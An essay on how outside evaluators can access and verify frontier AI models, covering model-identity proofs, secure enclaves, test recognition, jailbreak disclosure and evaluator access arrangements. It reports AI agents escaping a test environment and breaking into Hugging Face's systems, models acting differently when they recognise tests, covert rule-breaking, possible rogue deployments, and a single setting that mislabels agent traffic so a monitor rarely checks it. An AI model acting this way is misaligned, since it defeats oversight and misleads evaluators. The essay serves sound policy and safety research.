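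Activation records and fine-tuned weights should stay on the developer's servers, since no checker can establish what they contain. Evaluators seldom need to take the activations away, because a result such as a lie detector's accuracy is a single number. Leaving the fine-tuned weights behind is a greater loss, because other researchers can't confirm a result without them. Evaluators can instead take out their training examples and code once an expert has read them. Another approved evaluator can then repeat the fine-tuning on the developer's servers, if the developer still has the same version of the model.

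## Confirming which model was tested and keeping the test secret

An evaluator who repeats a colleague's fine-tuning usually has to take the developer's word that the model hasn't changed. Companies that supply material about themselves can gain from supplying the wrong material, and even honest companies make mistakes that outsiders can miss for years.

### Facebook's missing users and Huawei's unmatched code

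Facebook gave academics a huge dataset on how people interacted with links on its site, through a research consortium called Social Science One. On September 10, 2021, the company announced that it had accidentally left out the roughly half of its US users who had no detectable political leanings. By then researchers had been using the data for two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

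ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) credits Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher in Italy, with catching the flaw. Engadget traces the discovery to a transparency report Facebook published in August, which gave outsiders a second set of figures to compare with the data it had given researchers.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran one of the affected studies in *Addendum to: Research note*. Their estimate of fake news as a share of clicks in the dataset fell from 10 to 7 per cent, although their main finding held. The missing users had clicked on less fake news, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was. This suggests an honest mistake. But the team could correct its figures only because Facebook gave it the full data.

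UK officials had a similar problem with telephone networks. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, opened a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared specialists examine its products for the government. They read the source code that programmers write, but the equipment runs a binary, the file that a program called a compiler produces from the source. To confirm that the two correspond, an inspector compiles the source herself and compares the result with the installed binary. If every bit matches, she has inspected the right code. Even when the source is right, the binaries can differ, because a compiler may write the date or a folder name into the file. The manufacturer therefore has to make its builds repeatable and explain any remaining differences.

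In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that Huawei couldn't prove its equipment ran the code it had submitted (Fortune, 2019). The security firm Finite State said that eight years of work had established a match for only one device (InfoQ, 2019). Finite State was in a public dispute with Huawei at the time, but the official figures are also low. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) counts eight product builds that met the standard during 2020. Huawei had promised matches for all the network products it sold in the UK from December 2020. The board complained of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering but did not allege that Huawei had submitted false code.

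### What counts as the same model

A language model's weights are the counterpart of the binary, and a computer can easily compare two sets of them. But customers use a larger system, which also includes standing instructions, filters and sometimes a router that sends easy questions to a smaller model. A developer can change any of these without touching the weights or telling anyone. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when any of them no longer holds.

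Sometimes the tested model differs from the released one from the start. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick but submitted an experimental version, tuned for conversation, to LMArena, a website where visitors compare two models' anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The experimental version ranked second. When LMArena ranked the released version, it came 32nd. LMArena could test the released version because its weights were public, whereas a closed model's developer would have to cooperate.

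Outsiders may also get no access to the model they most need to examine. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

A developer may also have a good reason to change the weights between the evaluation and the release, such as extra safety training. The evaluator then has to repeat at least some of her tests, because nobody can compare two sets of weights and explain how the difference will affect behaviour. Huawei's engineers, by contrast, could explain that two files differed only in a date.

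### Asking the developer, or comparing the answers

In the simplest check, the developer signs a statement that lists the model version, the standing instructions and the filters, and promises to report changes. A statement can cover the whole system, which no technical method yet does, but the auditor has to trust the developer. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

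An evaluator can also compare the answers she received during the test with those that customers receive. If the tested model answers "yes" to a question 60 per cent of the time and the public model 50 per cent, she needs nearly 400 answers from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Using many different prompts helps, because two models that agree on one prompt often differ on others.

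Gao, Liang and Guestrin used this approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published, and 11 services gave detectably different answers. With about ten answers per prompt, their test typically caught deliberate changes to a model 77 per cent of the time. A detected difference doesn't prove that anyone swapped the model, because the service may have compressed the weights to save money. A dishonest developer could also pass the test by serving the approved model only to accounts or prompts that looked like a check.

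Access to the model's internals allows a more sensitive check. *TOPLOC*, a 2025 method, records small fingerprints of the activations while the model writes. Someone else can then rerun the text and compare the fingerprints. In its designers' experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. However, rerunning the text requires the weights. For a closed model, a government institute that the developer trusts with a copy could run the check, but an ordinary evaluator couldn't.

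### Proving which weights answered

Cryptography offers a way to check which model was tested without access to the weights. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with academic researchers and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider could commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it.

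The provider first computes and publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fits only one exact set of weights. After the model answers a request, the provider's hardware produces a proof that the committed weights generated the answer. The user's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a kind of proof that is quick to check and reveals nothing about the weights. If the provider had used different weights, it could not practically construct a proof that passes.

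The team tested FlashProve on the public weights of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Making proofs on one H100 processor | About 110 tokens a second |
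| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof without a graphics processor | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Extra processor time compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times |

*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. The same number of tokens would take about nine seconds at FlashProve's rate.

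Proving every reply to every customer at more than 70 times the normal cost is out of the question. An evaluator needs far fewer proofs. FlashProve can make them after the model has replied, so she could collect all her results first and then choose replies at random for the developer to prove. If the developer had swapped the model on 5 per cent of requests, the chance that 60 proofs would expose it is

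1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

At the reported speeds, one H100 could produce 60 full-length proofs in under ten minutes, and the evaluator could check them in 17 minutes. The proofs would total about 1.1 gigabytes, so a developer that capped outgoing data at 10 megabytes a day would have to exempt them from the cap or let the evaluator check them on site.

Such audits aren't possible for most serious evaluations yet. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, while a model that spends hours trying to break into a network may produce many thousands of tokens. The team wrote its security guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but won't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that neither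 Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy the system.

Even in a finished version, a proof about the weights wouldn't show whether a filter outside the model had blocked or rewritten something. It would also link the evaluation to the public product only if customers received proofs against the same fingerprint. With those proofs, LMArena's visitors could have discovered that the Maverick they were voting for wasn't the one Meta had released.

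### When the model recognises the test

Even if the evaluator has established that customers will use exactly the weights she tested, her results may mislead her, because the same weights can behave differently in a test and in ordinary use. Reading a record doesn't change it, but a model receives the test as input, so anything artificial about the test can affect the reply. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. A model can learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

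In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests. They gathered 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell which was which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, while people reached 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on chats. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now old, and current models may well recognise tests more reliably.

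A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently in one. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined that link. Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from its user. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, but remarks that this might be a test also became more common in the model's written reasoning. By altering those remarks, the researchers found that awareness of a test reduced covert actions and lack of awareness increased them. So the training may have worked less well in ordinary use than the drop to 0.4 per cent suggests, though how much less is unknown.

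A model's ability to recognise tests can have a large effect on a clean result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of ordinary tasks, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and faces 200 independent tests.

| Share of tests it recognises | Misbehaviour rate in the tests | Chance that all 200 look clean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 1% | 13% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 45% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 82% |
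| All | 0% | 100% |

If the model recognises none of the tests, 200 clean results are strong evidence that it misbehaves less than 2 per cent of the time. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, the evaluator needs 1,000 clean results for equally strong evidence, and if it recognises them all, no number is enough. The evaluator doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises.

She can make the tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real customers' tasks, although the developer holds those and privacy law may restrict their use. She can also read the model's reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic's staff went further with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the activations associated with recognising a test, and saw misbehaviour increase in some tests. An outside evaluator would need AL3, the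 white-box level of access, to repeat this, and such experiments are among the best reasons to grant it.

### Who sees the questions

A model will recognise a test most easily if the questions were in its training data. This isn't a concern when researchers are given access to records. On a platform such as OpenSAFELY, the custodian runs the researcher's code and can read it, which is a safeguard because the custodian can spot an attempt to extract someone's diagnosis. When an evaluator sends test questions to a developer's servers, the same visibility is a weakness, because the developer can train its next model on the questions and raise the model's score even if its abilities or conduct don't improve. This could happen by accident if the developer's staff reused stored conversations for training without removing the tests.

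When test questions become public, models may memorise some of them. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems to match the style and difficulty of a well-known public set. Some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old set. The newest models at the time showed little sign of this.

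Contracts are the usual protection, and they can be weak. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch also withheld some problems so that it could check for suspicious differences between scores on those and scores on the shared ones. Once an evaluator runs withheld questions through an ordinary interface, she should assume that the developer has them. Writing replacements is expensive when each takes an expert several days. Questions about weapons may also contain dangerous or classified information that an official evaluator can't show the developer.

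The developer wants to hide the model from the evaluator, and the evaluator wants to hide the test from the developer. In *Position* (2025), Bucknall, Trager and Osborne call this the problem of mutual privacy and argue that current access arrangements handle the evaluator's side particularly badly. That seems right, since most data-access schemes were designed to let the custodian see all of the researcher's work.

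### Running the test in a sealed machine

A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. An evaluation could run as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will put the questions to the model and score the answers. Both inspect the program, which contains neither the questions nor the weights.
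2. The enclave loads the program. The processor then signs a report on exactly which software is running, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Each side checks the report from its own computer. If the software is what they agreed on, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test, releases the agreed scores and erases everything else.

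The program can also compute a fingerprint of the weights it loaded. If the developer serves customers from similar machines, the customers can compare fingerprints with a tiny fraction of the computation FlashProve needs. But they would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, whereas FlashProve relies on mathematics.

OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that develops privacy software, tried this kind of evaluation in a pilot with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The pilot used GPT-2, a small model with public weights, and public biology questions in place of secret material. It therefore showed that the steps work together, but not whether a developer would trust an enclave with its best model. That model would also need many processors, and the connections between them would have to be protected.

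Speed is less of an obstacle. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu et al., 2024) reports an overhead below 7 per cent for most typical language-model queries on one processor, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data in and out of the processor, so it mattered less when the processor had more to compute.

The larger worry is someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published the TEE.fail attack. They placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign the reports in step 2. An attacker with those keys can make an unprotected machine pass for a sealed one, and the team showed that they also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI processors. If the developer hosts the enclave, it has physical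 access and a reason to look at the questions. If the evaluator hosts it, the weights are at risk. A data centre run by someone both sides trust would be safer, but both would then depend on its guards and staff as well as on the chip.

Mutual privacy also conflicts with safeguards that do carry over from data access. A developer that can't see the questions can't check that the evaluator is staying within her approved scope, or stop her if she starts asking for help with a real attack. It also can't check the transcripts, though this matters little if the enclave releases only scores, which carry very little information. But the evaluator then can't read the answers to find out why the model failed, or whether it recognised the test. Enclaves therefore suit fixed tests with automatic scoring much better than open-ended investigation, in which the evaluator reads each answer before deciding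 what to ask next.

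## Reporting flaws to the developer before publishing them

An evaluator who follows up on a model's answers will eventually find a flaw and have to decide whom to tell first. Security researchers normally tell the product's maker first, under a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The procedure is a compromise between finders who want to warn the public and makers who want time to repair the product.

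### How it works for software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a phone app lets anyone read a stranger's messages by changing an account number in a request. She privately sends the developer the steps to reproduce the flaw. Engineers repeat the steps, confirm the flaw and write a patch, and she publishes after users install it. If the developer ignores her, she publishes anyway after a deadline, commonly 90 days from her report.

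When a flaw affects several companies, she can go through a coordinator. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). The center passes the report to every affected company, arranges a period of silence while the companies work on fixes, and then publishes an advisory.

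The procedure depends on four conditions: the flaw is specific enough for an engineer to reproduce, the patch removes it, users can install the patch, and the deadline gives the developer a reason to hurry.

The usual 90-day wait before publishing a flaw may soon seem too long. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. From January 2027, Anthropic will give software makers 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, and turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply. It reasons that AI helps makers write patches faster, and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone using another. If someone else has, to take an invented figure, a 1 per cent chance of finding a bug each day, the bug has a 40 per cent chance of staying private for 90 days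 and a 74 per cent chance of staying private for 30.

### One jailbreak among many

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Their report led to the US order that made Anthropic take the model offline. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier to repair the flaw. The classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 was back online on July 1, less than three weeks after the order.

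This was a fast repair by software standards, but the classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding, a side effect that software patches seldom have. The repair also targeted a single technique. 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, said it already had 11 jailbreaks when that one made headlines. 0DIN benefits from a high count, and Anthropic regarded the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by then as minor. But Anthropic also says that full robustness is probably impossible for any model, and that flaws in software are generally easier to find and patch than those in models.

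Larger tests suggest the same thing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which participants attacked AI agents through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent reads. Successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the competition ended, so the attackers weren't running out of attacks that worked. Participants could reuse a successful trick, so the count doesn't measure how many separate weaknesses each model had.

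Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four leading models. The attacks combined simple techniques that were already public. Blocking these combinations one at a time would take a developer a long time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more hopeful about methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If those methods work well, the flaw to report and repair would be the class, with a single prompt serving only as evidence of it.

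### How long a fix lasts

Few researchers have gone back to measure whether a repair held. One exception is *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), whose main experiments date from May 2026. After disclosing their attack, the researchers tried it on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack was much weaker than before but still partly worked, while the older attacks they compared it with either failed or never got past the filters. Because the model had also changed, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the disclosure.

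*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested known jailbreak techniques on eight models with public weights. On average, unsafe responses rose from 11.08 per cent on plain requests to 18.65 per cent under attack. Nearly all of the increase came from the three smallest models, which got worse by about 21 percentage points. The five larger models, taken together, barely changed, and three of them gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than on plain requests.

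The larger models may be more robust, or, as Maple and colleagues suggest, some models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless. A developer could cause this by accident if it received a jailbreak written as a scene in a play and trained the model on that example. The model might then refuse harmless requests to write a play but still answer the dangerous question when someone presents it as a radio script. The reported prompt would no longer work, so the developer could close the report in good faith without having fixed the weakness.

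### Installing the fix, and enforcing the deadline

Closed models meet one of the four conditions better than software does. A developer that changes a filter on its own servers protects every customer at once, while a phone's owner can put off an update for months. Released weights don't have this advantage, because the developer can't patch copies that other people hold.

The publication deadline is harder to apply to AI models. Users can at least stop using an app when a researcher publishes an unpatched flaw in it, but if she publishes a prompt that gets a model to help with chemical weapons, the people in danger can't protect themselves, and most of them have never used the model. A responsible finder won't carry out a threat to publish such a prompt, and the developer knows it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model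 had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

A finder can still set a deadline for publishing a warning rather than the prompt itself. She can announce that a jailbreak exists, roughly what it unlocks and whether the developer has fixed it. This puts less pressure on the developer than publishing a working exploit would, though it could still embarrass a company that advertises its safeguards.

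### When other developers have the same flaw

Jailbreaks that work on one company's model often work on another's. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier public competition, found that attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and that models from the same developer shared weaknesses. The rate of transfer may be lower than such competitions suggest, because participants in the 2026 competition could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next.

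Even a modest rate complicates the timetable. Suppose an attack works on three companies' models and the finder tells only the first. That company repairs its model in ten days, she publishes, and attackers have a method to try on the other two. She should therefore notify all three and wait for the slowest. If the attack also works on a model with public weights, the last repair will never come, so she eventually has to publish without the working details or not publish at all.

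Bounty contracts can stop her from notifying the others. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that produce help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether someone who has signed may warn another developer about the same attack. This seems a poor way to handle the most dangerous jailbreaks, and it is in tension with Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, which argues that developers need a process for disclosing significant risks to each other.

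An exception for other affected developers would be easy to write, because Anthropic has already written one elsewhere. Its bounty policy for ordinary security flaws lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies. The cyber jailbreak programme it opened after the Fable 5 affair does the same and requires no non-disclosure agreement.

Developers could also forward flaw reports to each other directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to an information-sharing agreement run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the public doesn't know how much they use it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors.

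### One report for everyone affected

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would receive flaw reports on a standard form and forward them by subject, so the finder would not have to work out where to send them. For instance, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged with the name of any of its Llama models, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

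Longpre and colleagues have since built part of this in a tool called FLARE-AI. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several models currently has to find each company's reporting channel and fill in a different form for each. The forms in the group's survey had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. FLARE-AI has six required fields. It turns the answers into a machine-readable file, suggests recipients, and sends the file to the developers, agencies and databases that the reporter picks. The form also checks at the start whether the flaw involves sexual images of children, because in that case even holding the evidence may be a crime and the reporter needs to go to the authorities.

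A central store of unrepaired jailbreaks would attract thieves, so FLARE-AI doesn't keep the reports. But this leaves nobody responsible for following up when a company doesn't respond or for deciding when the embargo ends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do both, and to grade each jailbreak so that developers no longer grade those found in their own models. FLARE-AI can route reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which has experience coordinating disclosure. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether their tool FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker repairs.

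### Defect or design?

All of this assumes that the finder and the developer agree that something is broken, as they usually do for ordinary security flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36 per cent had no way to report a flaw, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI flaws explicitly. The table gives the share of cases in which a policy accepted each kind of report.

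| Kind of flaw | In scope |
|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals, such as unauthorised access to data | 91% |
| Extraction of the model | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucination, meaning confident false statements | 17% |

The software practice of reporting a flaw to the developer before publishing it works well for AI flaws that the developer can fix. If one customer can read another's conversations, the developer can correct the account controls and check that this is no longer possible. The attack that recovered a model's last layer was similar, because the developers could respond by changing their interfaces.

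How serious a flaw is depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks based on how far each one takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. One of their examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then but would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

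Deception and bias raise a harder problem because evaluators and developers can disagree about what a model should do, and no test can settle that disagreement. Suppose an evaluator reports bias because a model advises women to ask for lower salaries than men with the same experience. The developer might reply that the model is accurately describing what employers pay.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could soon do harm with it, and a specific fix is feasible. Universal jailbreaks can qualify. Transluce generally reports vulnerabilities to the developer first and publishes within 60 days. It decides case by case whether to give advance notice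 of behavioural flaws such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

An embargo is worthwhile when secrecy keeps attackers from exploiting a flaw while someone repairs it. If the flaw is that a model flatters its users, secrecy mostly protects the developer's sales, since users who knew could choose another product. The hard cases are in between. If a model can be talked into manipulating people, for example, publishing the flaw would inform both customers and would-be manipulators.

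### Protection for the people who report

Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks the developer's terms of use, so anyone who does it risks losing their account and perhaps being sued. Security researchers can often rely on a safe harbour, which HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, describes as an organisation's clear statement that it authorises good-faith security research and won't take legal action over it. The US Justice Department also announced in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting such research under the main federal hacking law. But HackerOne's chief legal officer says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

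In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies for similar protection. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) summarises the proposal, which combines a legal promise not to sue with a technical promise not to suspend or throttle the accounts of vetted researchers. The technical promise matters more for AI than for most software, because a researcher can take an app apart on her own computer but can't study a closed model without an account. It is also harder to grant, since a criminal's jailbreak attempts look like a researcher's. Klyman and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers help to vet people in advance, or at least hear appeals after a suspension.

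Developers have only partly adopted safe harbours. None of the seven in the original study offered comprehensive protection. In response to an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on "model issues" and, in some limited cases, to academic safety research. Cohere permitted stress tests of its models but did not explicitly promise legal protection. HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, under which a company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, but the announcement named no company that had adopted it. In its security bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules, but it alone judges whether they acted in good faith, and it excludes jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper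 and Gleave.

### What carries over

Developers can use the whole software disclosure procedure, including the deadline, for broken account controls and leaking interfaces. For jailbreaks, the private report, the coordinator and a deadline for the public warning still apply. But the finder needs a new way to check the repair, because the developer may have blocked only the examples she sent.

She can hold some back. If she has 40 variants of an attack, she can report 20 and try the others after the fix. A fix that stops 90 per cent of variants, each independently of the rest, would let at least one of the 20 through with a probability of

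1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

Transluce's policy allows this kind of holding back, but it also has an exception for binding agreements. An evaluator may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get privileged access to a model, and the developer's terms may then prevent her from following her own disclosure policy.

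## Who grants access and sets its scope

Evaluators sign restrictive agreements because the developer decides whether they get any access. In the older data-access and disclosure schemes, someone with much less to lose from the research usually makes that decision.

### Three gatekeepers

When researchers ask ONS for wage data, a panel checks that the project serves the public. Like NHS England, ONS sells no product that the findings could harm, so it has no reason to prefer researchers who expect favourable results. If anything, it leans towards caution, because it would take the blame for a leak and gets little credit for a good study.

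A drug company has a stake in who reanalyses its trials, so in 2014 Johnson & Johnson handed decisions about access to its trial data to the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) project. Researchers send YODA their proposals, the company can comment on them, and Yale decides. Johnson & Johnson funds the project and could stop taking part, but it can't turn away a critic whose proposal is sound.

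In 2011 Medtronic, a maker of medical devices, gave Yale about $2.5 million and its trial data on Infuse, a product that surgeons use to fuse bones in the spine. Critics had accused the company of playing down the product's harms. Yale chose two research teams to analyse the data separately, and in 2013 both reported that Infuse offered little or no meaningful benefit over a bone graft. This is the closest precedent for AI evaluation, since the company paid for a study of its own product and supplied the data but didn't choose the researchers.

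Large online platforms have the same conflict of interest, and EU law takes the decision away from them. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives it to a regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is often Ireland. The route for data that aren't public opened in October 2025 and works as follows:

1. A researcher applies to that regulator, or to the one in her own country, which makes a first assessment and passes it on.
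2. The regulator checks that she belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the result, discloses her funding and can keep the data secure. She must need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, and must promise to publish her results free of charge.
3. If she passes, the regulator orders the platform to give her access by a set date.
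4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet her needs.
5. The regulator decides on the changes within another 15 days.

A trade secret can change how a researcher accesses the data, for instance by requiring a secure environment, but the platform can't block the request just by citing one.

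The best-known enforcement concerns a different part of Article 40, which covers data that anyone can see on a platform. Researchers apply to the platforms themselves for these data. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made applying too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. These cases provide little evidence about how well the newer route works, but they show that companies can hinder research when they handle the applications.

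| Gatekeeper | Who proposes the study | Who decides | What the organisation under study can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | The researcher | ONS and its panel | Nothing, in most cases |
| YODA | The researcher | Yale | Comment, or leave the scheme |
| Article 40 | The researcher | A regulator | Ask for changes |
| AI developer | The developer or the evaluator | The developer | Refuse, narrow the study or end it |

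A researcher under any of the three older schemes starts with her own question. An AI evaluator may also have her own question, but she has to negotiate it with the company whose product and safety claims she wants to judge. That company usually also decides how much time she gets and provides her computing power.

### METR's pilot and the silent exit

METR tried to loosen this dependence in early 2026. It asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to take part in a joint assessment of their internal AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a company's own systems. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model, read the model's unedited reasoning, and ask about matters such as how the company monitors its agents. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of them running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier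 Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't yet make the deployment hard to shut down.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier contracts. But any company could leave silently until it approved the use of its confidential information. METR says its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the exit option and its judgement about which redactions to contest.

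A published report is harder to interpret if companies can leave the assessment without readers being told. Suppose ten companies join, five of them have a serious weakness, and three of those five leave when they see the findings. The report then covers seven companies, two of which have the weakness, so it shows a rate of 29 per cent instead of the 50 per cent found among all ten. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know that anyone left. The four companies in METR's report all stayed, but nobody outside the pilot could tell from the list whether a fifth had left.

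METR depends on the companies it evaluates, but it can still criticize them. In the same month, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the sample size and wording, among other things. The greater worry is that some reviews never happen and that companies don't invite evaluators who might ask harder questions.

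Deeper access can also expose flaws that a company has missed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. The system used a label to decide which traffic to watch, and changing a single setting gave an agent's traffic the wrong label, which made the monitor much less likely to check it. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

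### From a pledge to four contracts

That exercise and the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in were the first attempts at embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. On September 12 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

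The promise is important because a model may pose a danger long before it goes on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on a company's monitors and procedures, which customers can't see through their interface.

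The pledges left the details open. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed them but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI named four priority areas for assessment on September 22. The first is the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the conditions that the argument relies on. It also wants outsiders to test its safeguards with grey-box access. These are sensible subjects, but a safety case starts from claims that the company chose to make, so an evaluator who checks only those claims could overlook a risk that the company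 never mentioned. OpenAI does say that it wants assessors to find risks it has missed, but they need some freedom to investigate beyond those claims to do so.

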